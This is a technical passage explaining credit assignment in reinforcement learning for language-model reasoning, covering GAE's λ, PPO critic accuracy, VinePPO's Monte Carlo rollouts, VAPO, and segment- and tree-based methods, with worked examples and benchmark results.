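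Intermediate values of λ spread credit backwards. In the λ = 0.5 column, the opening phrase gets half of the key idea's credit just because it comes right before it. Real systems apply λ per token, not per step, so a token l positions before a jump in value gets credit for it with weight λˡ. At the common setting of 0.95, the weight is about a half at 14 tokens and 0.006 at 100. A filler phrase right before a decisive token therefore gets nearly full credit, but would get almost none a paragraph earlier. With a perfect critic, this spillover is only noise that averages out across responses, because the value falls when the key idea doesn't follow the phrase.

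### What a low λ costs when the critic is wrong

If a perfect critic were available, λ = 0 would be the obvious choice. To see the problem with an imperfect one, rewrite the GAE formula as

Âₜ = (1 − λ) [V̂(sₜ₊₁) + λ V̂(sₜ₊₂) + … ] + λᵐ R − V̂(sₜ)

where m is the number of tokens after token t, and the bracket has m terms. The final term, V̂(sₜ), is a baseline, so it does not bias the update even when it is badly wrong. The predictions in the bracket are about states that the token led to, so their errors do not cancel. At λ = 0.95, a token with 100 tokens after it has a weight of 0.006 on the actual reward and 0.994 on the critic's predictions.

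The earlier choice between "Okay" and "Let's see" has no effect on the chance of success. If the critic's prediction is 0.02 higher after "Okay", then at λ = 0 this error raises the log-odds of "Okay" by an average of 0.005 per response, whatever the outcome. After 100 responses, the error has added 0.5, compared with about 2.4 from random drift under uniform credit. It exceeds the drift after about 2,400 responses, and after 10,000 the totals are 50 and 24. So a small but persistent error can reinforce an incidental phrase more than uniform credit would.

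The calculation assumes that the error persists. Refitting on new outcomes should gradually remove it, since "Okay" does not lead to more correct answers. But a difference of 0.02 is hard to detect when each outcome is 0 or 1, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime.

### An audit of PPO's critic

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how accurate such a critic is in practice. They trained the open model DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH with carefully tuned PPO. For each reasoning step they examined, they sampled 256 continuations and used the average reward as ground truth.

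By the standard measure, explained variance, the critic looked healthy. The formula is

1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

where v is the true value of a state, v̂ the prediction, and v̄ the average true value. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the critic does no better than predicting the average everywhere. PPO's critic scored between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks, which they take as evidence that it was not undertrained.

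The critic did much worse on stricter tests. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the ground truth started low and rose only to about 65%. Some predictions were high for states with almost no chance of success, and others were low for states almost certain to succeed. The ground truth is noisy, with a standard error of up to 0.03, so even a perfect critic would miss the 0.05 band about one time in ten at states with a true value of 0.5. This noise explains only part of the shortfall.

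In the most telling test, the team sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic's highest prediction went to the step with the highest measured value. The critic stayed near the 20% accuracy of random guessing for most of training and improved only slightly towards the end. VinePPO's estimates, which average the rewards of a few fresh continuations, identified the best step with high accuracy throughout, so the task was feasible.

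The critic's errors also grew as a response went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble texts the critic has already seen, so it can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied. Their temperature experiments fit this explanation, though they did not test memorization directly. Higher sampling temperatures make the policy's responses more diverse, but PPO did not benefit from the extra exploration, and it diverged at a temperature of 1.0.

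A critic can explain 80% of the variance in state values and still fail to tell a good step from a bad one. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with an average value of 0.8, and half are hard, with an average of 0.2. Within each problem, half of the states are 0.15 above its average and half are 0.15 below. The variance is 0.09 between problems and 0.0225 within them, for a total of 0.1125. A critic that only distinguishes easy problems from hard ones has a mean squared error of 0.0225, so its explained variance is exactly 0.8. But it predicts the same value for every possible next step in the same problem, so it can rank those steps only by chance. At λ = 0, this critic would give zero credit to every token except the last.

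Learning more would barely reduce the critic's training loss. If two equally likely next steps have true values of 0.525 and 0.475, a critic that predicts 0.5 for both has an expected squared error of 0.2500 against the 0-or-1 outcomes, and a critic that predicts both values exactly has 0.2494. Nearly all of the loss comes from the randomness of the outcome, and learning the difference between the steps reduces it by only about 0.25%. Since most steps change the chance of success little or not at all, most of the differences the critic would need to learn for step-level credit are about this small.

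The audit does not show that poor ranking limited PPO's performance in these experiments. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched over values of λ from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best. At λ = 1, the credit is R − V̂(sₜ), which does not depend on the critic's predictions for later states. Errors in the baseline hurt training at this setting by adding noise, but they add no bias. Poor ranking is a good explanation of why lower values of λ did not help.

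### Why PPO collapsed on long responses

The responses in that audit were at most 1,024 tokens long. Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance studied much longer ones in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), where "CoT" means chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of the desired format, then trained it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With λ = 0.95 and a critic that began as a reward model, PPO's responses became drastically shorter, and its accuracy on AIME was 5.6%. GRPO reached 35.8% with the same limit of about 8,000 tokens.

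Yuan and colleagues attribute the shrinking responses to the critic's initialization. The critic started as a reward model that had been trained to score text only at the final token and gave low scores to unfinished text. It therefore predicted rising values along the response, so early tokens received positive credit regardless of their merit. This bias was strong enough to wreck the policy. They fixed it by freezing the policy, having it write responses, and training the critic on the outcomes before the main training. After 100 steps of main training, the policy scored 30.1% on AIME with 100 steps of critic pretraining, compared with 20.6% with 50 steps and 25.1% with 150. They attribute the lower score at 150 steps to overfitting.

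They also changed what the critic learns from. Standard PPO uses the same λ to compute the critic's training targets. With λ below 1, those targets are largely the critic's own earlier predictions, and the reward enters with the tiny weight λᵐ. Far from the end of a long response, the critic then learns almost nothing from the outcome. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and varied it only for the policy's credit:

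| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 |

Here λ = 1 was the worst setting, the opposite of what Kazemnejad and colleagues found. Longer responses and a pretrained critic could each explain the difference, and neither study separates them. The result is encouraging for credit assignment, because at λ = 0.99 the weight on a later change in value falls to about a third after 100 tokens, so any one change has little effect on the advantage estimates for most of an 8,000-token response.

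Yuan and colleagues also claim that plugging an arbitrary value function into GAE adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation removes V̂(sₜ), the prediction before the token, but predictions for later states remain in the formula when λ < 1, so the claim is true at λ = 1 but not in general below it.

With responses of up to about 16,000 tokens, their method scored 48.8% on AIME, against 38.9% for GRPO. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 48.8% to GRPO's 49.4%, and on Codeforces programming problems it scored 12.8% to 12.6%. The gain was confined to mathematics, which made up most of the training data.

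None of this shows that the repaired critic can rank steps. During pretraining, its loss fell quickly and then slowly, and Yuan and colleagues interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens are more advantageous. But they monitored only the loss and the explained variance, and a critic can do well on both while ranking steps at random.

The same team, with more members, developed the approach further a month later. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, point out that a fixed λ suits some response lengths and not others, and make it depend on the length l:

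λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 l)

A response of 1,000 tokens gets λ = 0.98, and one of 10,000 tokens gets 0.998. The weights in the GAE sum then add up to about 5% of the response length, so credit spreads back over more tokens in longer responses. This reduces dependence on the critic there, but a jump in value also reinforces a longer run of preceding tokens, including incidental ones.

*VAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B to 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO and 5% for plain PPO. Much of this gain depended on the critic. When components were removed one at a time, accuracy was 11% without the critic's pretraining (50 steps in this study), 33% without the separate λ for the critic, and 45% without the length-dependent λ. The critic's learning rate was twice the policy's so that the critic could keep up with changes in the policy.

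Part of *VAPO*'s 10-point lead over DAPO comes not from better credit but from an added loss that raises the probability of every token in correct responses. Removing that loss lowered the score by 6 points. The loss has no wrong responses to offset these increases, and in this kind of training Cheng and colleagues saw mostly template and formatting tokens gain probability. The most accurate version of *VAPO* therefore includes a loss that is likely to reinforce incidental content. *VAPO* evaluates the trained model's accuracy and the stability of training, but not the critic's ranking of steps.

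### Smaller critics in pairs

A critic can be smaller than the policy, which saves memory because a full-sized critic roughly doubles what training needs. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025, *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*) found that a critic of 0.6 billion parameters could guide a policy of 8 billion, though less well than a full-sized critic. Averaging two small critics barely helped at first because their predictions were nearly identical. Both had started as copies of the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. The team then trained each critic on a different half of the responses to each prompt, which made their predictions differ enough for averaging to help.

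With this method, two critics of 1.7 billion parameters could guide a 14-billion-parameter policy, which a single critic of that size had failed to do. Liu and colleagues report gains over ordinary PPO of more than 6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and about 3% for policies of 8 and 14 billion. With two 4-billion-parameter critics, the 14-billion policy also beat GRPO by about 3 points. Liu and colleagues trained on responses of up to 8,192 tokens and leave tests with more varied random seeds to future work.

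Liu and colleagues also used the gap between the two critics' predictions as a signal. Where the critics agreed closely, the algorithm set the token's credit to zero, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn there. Doing this for the 20% of states with the closest agreement added about 6 points when the algorithm reused each batch four times. The words where the critics disagreed most were typically adverbs and interjections, which they consider irrelevant to the reasoning. At the 20% of states with the widest disagreement, the algorithm stopped encouraging variety but still assigned credit, even though the predictions there were the least reliable.

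In the main text, the paired critics assign higher values than an ordinary critic to text that GPT-4o had labelled as key reasoning behaviour. The main text contains no ranking test, and without measured values, readers cannot tell whether those higher predictions were more accurate.

### Critics that reason before they predict

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that the critic's design is a problem, not just its training. Judging a partial solution may require checking the algebra and working out what remains, but an ordinary critic has to produce its estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers. They cite theoretical results that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, such networks cannot compute some value functions that a model can compute by writing out intermediate reasoning. These are worst-case results and do not show that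 mathematics problems are among the hard cases.

Their experiment is more direct evidence. They froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained ordinary critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its values, with ten random seeds for each size. Average error was about the same at every size, but error varied sharply between seeds. Liu and colleagues found that the policy improved steadily when trained with larger critics. Both findings may be right, because the first experiment measured prediction error against a fixed policy, while Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of a policy in training.

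Shan and colleagues instead use a language model as the critic. It reasons in text about the partial solution and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10 in whole numbers. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the chance of success depends on which policy will finish the solution. Without training for the task, even GPT-5 predicted poorly, with a mean squared error of 0.164, or 0.129 when given the information about the policy. The team fine-tuned their critic on reasoning traces from GPT-5 and then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (r − v̂)² for predicting v̂ when the outcome was r. This reduced the error to 0.051.

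They also measured how well the critic ranked steps, which the other repair studies did not report. They sampled several candidate next segments, estimated the true value of each by averaging rollouts, and counted how often the critic scored the best one highest.

| Candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
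| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic does better than chance here, whereas the one in the VinePPO audit did not for most of its training. The difference may be because Shan and colleagues pretrained their critic on a fixed policy, but the models, problems and candidate steps also differ. The reasoning critic is clearly better than the ordinary one but still picks the wrong segment two times out of three when choosing among eight.

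The critic's errors are large compared with the effect of a typical step. A mean squared error of 0.051 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.23 in the chance of success. Some of that error would be the same before and after a step, so it would cancel when one value is subtracted from the other. But the critic scores each partial solution separately, and only in increments of 0.1. If its scores before and after a harmless phrase differ at all, the predicted value rises or falls by at least 0.1.

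An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the reasoning critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for Yuan and colleagues' pretrained critic, 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO. The reasoning critic kept its lead in repeated runs with different seeds. In those runs, GRPO and the pretrained critic performed about equally, so the 10-point advantage that Yuan and colleagues reported on a larger model did not reappear. Training with the best-ranking critic improved the policy by about 1.5 points and took roughly twice as much computation per iteration as ordinary PPO.

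## Monte Carlo rollouts from the middle of a response

A critic predicts a state's value from the text. We can also estimate the value more directly by having the language model finish the response several times from that state and counting how often it succeeds. This average over random samples is a Monte Carlo estimate. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., first posted in October 2024 and published at ICML 2025) replaces PPO's critic with these estimates and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged.

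### How VinePPO assigns credit

The model first writes a response in the ordinary way. The algorithm cuts the response into reasoning steps, each usually a sentence or an equation. It then feeds the text up to each step boundary back to the model, and from each of these states the current model samples K continuations to the end. These are the auxiliary rollouts. A program scores each one like any other response, and the average score is the estimated value of the state:

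V̂(s) = (1 / K) · Σₖ R(ηₖ)

where ηₖ is the k-th auxiliary rollout from s. A step's credit is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step gets that number. For the last step, the response's actual reward replaces the estimate after it.

The table applies this to the five-step example with K = 9. The success counts are made up but plausible given the true values.

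| Step | Rollouts that succeed from the state before it | Credit | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening phrase | 4 of 9 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Key idea | 3 of 9 | +0.56 | +0.5 |
| Linking phrase | 8 of 9 | +0.11 | 0 |
| Clumsy algebra | 9 of 9 | −0.22 | −0.1 |
| Final answer | 7 of 9 | +0.22 | +0.2 |

The two phrases get small credits that come only from sampling noise, and the algebra gets about twice the penalty it should. The credits still sum to the reward minus the estimated starting value, 1 − 4/9 ≈ 0.56, so an error in any later estimate only moves credit between the steps just before and after it.

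The name comes from the "vine" variant of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. The vine variant also sampled extra rollouts from states along a trajectory to estimate their values. Schulman and colleagues noted that it works only where the algorithm can return to an intermediate state. This is possible with text, but not in Gym, a widely used toolkit of test environments for reinforcement learning, which allows resets only to the starting state.

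Programs that play board games have long used rollouts too. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined them with a value network to search for good moves. VinePPO uses rollouts only to grade what the model has already written, not to choose what it writes.

### Why the average is right for any K

Hold the state sₜ and the chosen token aₜ fixed, and for simplicity treat a single token as the step. The auxiliary rollouts are fresh samples from the current model, so the average of V̂(s) over many repetitions is V(s), whether K is 1 or 1,000. Therefore

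E[V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ) | sₜ, aₜ] = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) = A(sₜ, aₜ)

The update multiplies the credit by ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), which does not depend on the rollouts, so the average update is the true policy gradient and K affects only the noise around it. A critic at λ = 0 differs mainly in that its errors can persist across batches. Its estimate for "Okay" may be 0.02 too high in every batch, while the rollout estimate is too high in some batches and too low in others.

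Giving every token in a step the same number also keeps the average correct. For a token in the middle of a step, the value at the end of the step, averaged over all the ways the model might finish the step, equals the value right after the token. The value at the start of the step was fixed before the model chose the token, so it acts as a baseline.

But within a step, credit is again uniform. Suppose the step containing the key idea begins with the word "So", and this choice has no effect on success. In the earlier example, the model finds the key idea 20% of the time, which raises its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9. Otherwise the chance drops to 0.275. Even with perfect value estimates, "So" gets +0.5 one time in five and −0.125 the rest of the time. This credit averages zero, but its variance is about 0.06, compared with 0.24 under uniform credit for the whole response. Incidental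 tokens inside decisive steps therefore still get credit or blame they didn't earn, though less than before. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe a trade-off in which shorter steps give finer credit but need more rollouts.

The guarantee has conditions. It covers the plain policy gradient, and VinePPO keeps PPO's clipping, so noise in the credit does not cancel exactly.

The rollouts must also start from the same situation as the original response. In Zhang's formal statement of this condition, comparing two branches gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if both start from the same effective state and share the same continuation policy, time limit, reward check and sources of randomness. In mathematics problems, feeding the text back nearly meets this condition, although it does not restore the model's internal computation exactly. For an agent, the files and websites it has changed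 must also be restored, or the rollouts measure the value of a different state.

### Why the auxiliary rollouts are not trained on

With K = 9, the five-step example needs 45 auxiliary rollouts for one training response. The algorithm discards them after counting their rewards, which looks wasteful because each is a complete attempt with a known outcome.

Kazemnejad and colleagues leave the auxiliary rollouts out of the training data because they have no credit assignment for them. To credit the steps of an auxiliary rollout, the algorithm would have to sample further rollouts from each of its intermediate states, and those rollouts would need credit too. Giving every step the same credit would take little computation, but it would bring back the noise that the method is meant to remove. Training on the auxiliary rollouts would also skew the data towards the later parts of responses, because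 each rollout continues an existing text, so late positions would appear in many more rollouts than early ones.

### How much noise K rollouts leave

The calculation in this part is an illustration, not a result from the VinePPO paper. It assumes that the chance of success after a step is exactly V, that all rollouts are independent samples from the current model, and that uniform credit uses the exact value of the prompt as its baseline, without dividing by a standard deviation.

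One rollout from a state with value V has variance V(1 − V), and the average of K rollouts has variance V(1 − V) / K. The credit of a step that changes nothing is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is

2V(1 − V) / K

Uniform credit gives the same step a variance of V(1 − V) if the value has not changed since the prompt. Two rollouts per state therefore match the variance of uniform credit, one rollout doubles it, and nine rollouts reduce it by a factor of 4.5.

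Uniform credit does worse later in the response because it still subtracts the prompt's value. The table gives the average squared credit on the two phrases in the example, which is all noise because both phrases deserve zero credit.

| Method | Opening phrase (V = 0.4) | Linking phrase (V = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| K = 1 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| K = 2 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| K = 3 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
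| K = 9 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

After the key idea in a response, even a single rollout per state beats uniform credit, and nine rollouts reduce the noise by a factor of 17. If a state's value is 0 or 1, all of its rollouts get the same reward, so the estimate has no noise.

VinePPO reduces noise even more for repeated habits. Suppose the model uses the same filler word in each of ten consecutive steps, none of which changes its 0.4 chance of success. Uniform credit gives each use +0.6 in a correct response, for a total of +6, and −0.4 in a wrong one, for a total of −4. Under VinePPO, the ten credits sum to the last value estimate minus the first, because the intermediate estimates cancel. With K = 9, that total has a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 4.9 for uniform credit. The comparison is idealized because the model represents the ten contexts differently, so the ten updates do not fully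 add up in its parameters. Still, uniform credit handles incidental content worst when it recurs throughout a response, as a verbal tic does.

Nine rollouts still give a noisy estimate of a single step's credit. The opening phrase's credit has a standard deviation of 0.23 and comes out at exactly zero only about 19% of the time. The key idea's credit of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.19, so it is usually detectable. Reducing the opening phrase's standard deviation to 0.05 would take 192 rollouts per state. The calculation also holds the number of training responses fixed. A developer could instead spend the same computation on more responses with uniform credit, which would reduce the noise in a different way.

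### Training results on MATH and GSM8K

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two open models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They first fine-tuned each model on the dataset's worked solutions, and every method started from the resulting checkpoint. The objective combined the usual 0-or-1 reward with a penalty for moving away from that checkpoint. Each method trained on 64 responses per question, eight in each of eight passes through the data. VinePPO also generated auxiliary rollouts, with K = 9, in addition to the 64 responses.

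The comparison included two methods that don't use reinforcement learning in the usual sense. RestEM repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own correct responses, and DPO+ trains on pairs of correct and wrong responses. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Method | RhoMath, GSM8K | RhoMath, MATH | DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 40.3 | 15.5 | 69.6 | 32.8 |
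| RestEM | 42.8 | 17.3 | 72.0 | 34.9 |
| RLOO | 44.5 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 36.8 |
| GRPO | 44.6 | 17.8 | 74.8 | 36.4 |
| DPO+ | 46.4 | 19.2 | 74.4 | 37.6 |
| PPO | 50.1 | 18.1 | 78.9 | 42.8 |
| VinePPO | 53.4 | 23.0 | 80.1 | 46.0 |

VinePPO came first in all four columns. Its lead over PPO was larger on MATH, the harder dataset, than on GSM8K, at 4.9 points against 3.3 for RhoMath and 3.2 against 1.2 for DeepSeekMath. On MATH, PPO improved RhoMath by 2.6 points over the starting checkpoint, while VinePPO improved it by 7.5. DeepSeekMath's 1.2-point lead on GSM8K is too small to be strong evidence. VinePPO's iterations were generally slower than PPO's, though they were faster with DeepSeekMath on GSM8K, where responses are short. In every comparison of total running time, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy sooner.

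The team also varied K on the smaller model:

| Dataset | PPO | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 18.1 | 19.9 | 21.2 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K | 50.1 | 50.1 | 51.9 | 53.4 |

Each tripling of K added between 1.3 and 1.8 points, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off at K = 9. This is good evidence that noise in the credit estimates was limiting the model's performance, because K changes only the amount of that noise.

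K = 1 beat GRPO and RLOO on both datasets, although using a single rollout per state doubles the variance for steps that come before the value has changed, such as an opening phrase. The lower noise on later steps and repeated habits probably outweighs this. Many states are also nearly decided, so even one rollout from them almost always gives close to the right value.

### Which steps received credit

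Kazemnejad and colleagues found near-zero advantages for most steps on MATH in both models. In one of their worked examples, the model has to find the vertex of a parabola. Its first step, factoring the equation, gets no credit. The step that proposes completing the square gets +0.2, and the step that carries it out gets +0.5. The remaining five steps all get zero, including a textbook sentence about where the vertex of a parabola lies. Uniform credit would have reinforced that sentence as strongly as completing the square.

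A second example is a wrong response. Given f(x) = 2x − 3 and a formula for g(f(x)), the model must find g(4), so it should look for the x that makes f(x) equal to 4. In its second step it decides to calculate f(4) instead, and that step gets −0.6. The later steps contain another mistake, but each gets zero because credit measures the change in the chance of success, and the model was already bound to fail. Over many responses the model would still learn to avoid that mistake, provided it also appears in attempts that could have succeeded.

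These examples show the method at its clearest because the team chose them as illustrations. The aggregate accuracy of the estimates is better evidence. For DeepSeekMath on MATH, VinePPO's value estimates were off by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.11 for PPO's critic. Throughout training, between 70% and 90% of VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of the ground truth. Their error shrank towards the end of a response, while the critic's grew.

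Some of that accuracy comes from the data. At a state with a true value of 0.4, the estimate from nine rollouts is within 0.05 of that value only if exactly four succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, and the average error is about 0.13. Since the average error over all states was 0.03 with K = 9, at most about a quarter of the states can have been that uncertain. Most were close to certain success or certain failure, where rollout estimates have almost no error. The same K would give worse estimates on problems where the outcome stays uncertain for longer.

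Kazemnejad and colleagues also compare methods by their generalization slope, the test accuracy a model reaches for a given accuracy on its training problems. VinePPO had the steepest slope on every model and dataset. RestEM, which reinforces every token of correct responses and has no wrong responses to offset this, began to overfit near the end of training. A model that fits its training problems by learning their incidental features should have a shallow slope, so VinePPO's steeper slope is what one would expect if it reinforced fewer of those features. This evidence is indirect, because accuracy doesn't measure which tokens became more likely.

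Their measurements of KL divergence, or how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the starting checkpoint, bear a little more directly on the question. VinePPO reached higher accuracy for the same amount of movement. The team attributes this to VinePPO leaving the many steps with zero credit out of the loss, so the update does not alter tokens that contributed nothing. This is plausible, but KL divergence adds up changes of all kinds, so it cannot separate a habit from a useful skill. A more effective update could also explain the result, since it too would improve the ratio of accuracy to movement.

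### How clean is the comparison with PPO?

Kazemnejad and colleagues compare PPO and VinePPO runs that differ in both the source of their values and the formula that turns values into credit. PPO used a critic and ran at λ = 1, where a token's credit is R − V̂(sₜ). VinePPO uses rollouts and the λ = 0 form, V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ), across a step. They argue that the comparison isolates the effect of better credit assignment, but they count only the change in how values are estimated.

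Most of VinePPO's noise reduction on incidental tokens, such as the opening phrase, comes from replacing the final reward with the value of the next state. If the algorithm used rollout estimates but kept PPO's formula, the credit R − V̂(sₜ) for a step that changes nothing would have variance V(1 − V)(1 + 1/K). For the opening phrase with K = 9, that is 0.27, which is slightly worse than uniform credit with an exact baseline and five times VinePPO's 0.05. Using the next state's value is safe with rollouts because their errors average out.

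The K = 1 run points in the same direction. A single rollout gives an estimate of 0 or 1, which is crude when the outcome is still open, yet this version tied with PPO on GSM8K and beat it on MATH. More precise values at open states can hardly explain that result. Another possible explanation is that a single rollout is nearly always right at states where the outcome is already decided, while PPO's critic sometimes made large errors there. Separating the explanations would require one run that uses rollout estimates in R − V̂(sₜ) and another that uses a critic's predictions in one-step differences.

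The objection questions the cause of the gain but doesn't undermine the gain itself. The search over PPO's settings included lower values of λ, and PPO did best without them, so the comparison uses a form of each method that suits it. VinePPO used settings tuned for PPO, which if anything put it at a disadvantage. The team ran the search on RhoMath and reused the results for DeepSeekMath, so the best λ for the larger model is less certain.

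VinePPO's lead over GRPO and RLOO calls for more caution because the VinePPO paper started those methods from PPO's settings and further tuned only the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint. With DeepSeekMath on MATH, GRPO finished 6.4 points behind PPO, but Shan and colleagues later found, in repeated runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, that GRPO performed about as well as PPO with a pretrained critic. If GRPO was under-tuned in the VinePPO experiments, its 9.6-point deficit to VinePPO on the same task overstates the benefit of step-level credit.

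### Longer responses and stronger critics

The responses in these experiments were at most 1,024 tokens long, while Yuan and colleagues trained on responses of 8,000 to 16,000. A long response usually has many more steps, and a model that checks its work can recover from many of its errors, so each step may change the chance of success by less. The noise per step does not shrink in proportion. If the key idea's gain of 0.5 were spread evenly over fifty steps, each step should get a credit of 0.01, but with K = 9 the noise on that credit is around 0.2, about twenty times as large. The noise still cancels over all fifty steps, since the credits add up to the total change, but the individual credits no longer show which steps raised the chance of success. Cutting the response into longer steps would help, but it would give the same credit to more incidental tokens.

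Critics have also improved since the comparison with PPO. Shan and colleagues' reasoning critic has a mean squared error of 0.051. At a state with a true value of 0.5, the mean squared error of K rollouts is 0.25 / K, so the critic is about as accurate there as five auxiliary rollouts. Rollouts still have the advantage of becoming exact as the outcome becomes certain, and their errors do not persist from one batch to the next.

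For this reason, some researchers have worked on critics instead. *TPPO* (2026) groups VinePPO with tree-search methods that get better intermediate values by sampling more, and aims to improve the value function without extra rollouts or supervision. It also describes SPPO (2026), which treats the whole response as one action with a single predicted value because its designers consider token-level credit in PPO unstable. VinePPO's results on short responses are strong evidence against that view, but they don't settle the question for responses ten or thirty times as long.

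## Segments, trees and targeted rollouts

VinePPO uses each auxiliary rollout only once, and with K = 9 a 100-step response needs 900 rollouts. Researchers have since tried to get more credit information from each rollout by cutting the response into fewer units, having many responses share a beginning, training on the rollouts themselves, or sampling only around one passage that looks decisive.

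### Boundaries at uncertain tokens

*Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) credits a segment the way VinePPO credits a step, but it doesn't place boundaries at line breaks or sentence ends. SPO-chain, the version for short responses, treats each token the model wrote with a probability below 0.9 as a cut point.

The rule makes sense because a near-certain token can hardly change the value. If the model picks a token with probability p, the value before it is

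V(before) = p · V(after) + (1 − p) · V(other)

where V(other) is the average value if the model had picked something else. The token's advantage is then

V(after) − V(before) = (1 − p) · [V(after) − V(other)]

Since values lie between 0 and 1, a token with probability 0.99 can change the chance of success by at most 0.01. Comparing rollouts from before and after a run of such tokens would mostly measure noise.

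For a fixed number of segments, SPO-chain chooses the boundaries that minimize Σₖ cₖ², where cₖ is the number of cut points in segment k. The sum is smallest when every segment has the same number of cut points, so in practice the algorithm sets a boundary after every few cut points. Guo and colleagues' main version uses five cut points per segment and nine rollouts per boundary.

In one of their examples, a word problem involves 24 maple trees worth $300 each, and the model writes 600 × 300 instead of 24 × 300. The model was uncertain at the digit 6, so the mistake falls on a cut point. But the rule finds uncertain tokens, which aren't always important. A free choice between "Okay" and "Let's see" is also a cut point, so a response with varied phrasing will use many of its cut points on phrasing. Credit is also uniform within a segment, as it is within VinePPO's steps, so longer segments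 give more filler tokens credit they didn't earn.

Guo and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, following VinePPO's setup. Two cut points per segment worked slightly better than five, and 100 worked much worse. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, SPO-chain performed about as well as VinePPO while estimating values at far fewer points. This is good evidence that step-by-step credit is finer than necessary for these short problems.

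### Updating only the uncertain tokens

SPO also masks every token with a probability of 0.9 or more out of the reward part of the update, and the remaining tokens get the segment's credit. The table shows test accuracy on GSM8K in percent. VinePPO's score comes from its own paper.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 |
| GRPO with the mask | 53.6 |
| VinePPO | 53.4 |
| SPO-chain without the mask | 55.0 |
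| SPO-chain with the mask | 56.7 |

In the second row, GRPO with the mask gives all remaining tokens uniform credit and samples no auxiliary rollouts, yet it gained 7.9 points over plain GRPO and matched VinePPO. Most of SPO-chain's 11-point lead over plain GRPO can therefore be achieved without estimating any values, and segment credit adds only about 3 points over masked GRPO. Guo and colleagues suggest that leaving out near-certain tokens reduces overfitting, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

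The mask also weakens the guarantee that an incidental token gets no push on average. Suppose the key idea comes early in a segment and raises the value from 0.4 to 0.9. Later in the segment, the model writes "thus" 95% of the time and "hence" 5% of the time, and the choice doesn't affect the outcome. The segment's credit averages +0.5 with either word. Without the mask, the frequent small pushes towards "thus" exactly offset the rare large pushes towards "hence". The mask removes the pushes towards "thus", because its probability is above 0.9, and leaves an average push of 0.024 per response towards "hence". In segments where the value falls, the push has the opposite sign. These pushes cancel only to the extent that the model treats the contexts alike, so the mask may teach a model to use rarer phrasing after good reasoning.

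### Comparing siblings in a tree

For long responses, Guo and colleagues replace the separate rollouts with a tree. The model writes several alternative first segments for the same prompt, then several continuations of each, and so on until the responses are complete. SPO-tree uses three levels with six branches at each point, which gives 216 complete responses per prompt. *TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same design, with up to eight branches at each of three levels.

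The algorithm scores the complete responses and works backwards. The estimated value of a segment's end state is the average over the segments that continue it, and the value at the end of a complete response is its reward. A segment's credit is its value minus the average value of its sibling group, which means all the segments that continue the same text, itself included:

A(n) = V̂(n) − mean of V̂ over the sibling group of n

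For example, a small tree might have three first segments, A, B and C, with three continuations of each. If four of the nine responses are correct, the estimated value of the prompt is 4/9, or about 0.44.

| First segment | Rewards of its continuations | Estimated value | Credit for the first segment | Credit for the continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | +0.56 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | −0.11 | +0.67, −0.33, −0.33 |
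| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | −0.44 | 0, 0, 0 |

Uniform credit would give +0.56 to every token of the four correct responses. The tree gives zero to whatever the model wrote after A, because all three continuations succeeded. The correct response that starts with B gets −0.11 for its first segment and +0.67 for its second, which sum to the same 0.56. These credits are still noisy because the sample is small. If B and C differ only in phrasing, their credits should be equal, but here they differ by 0.33.

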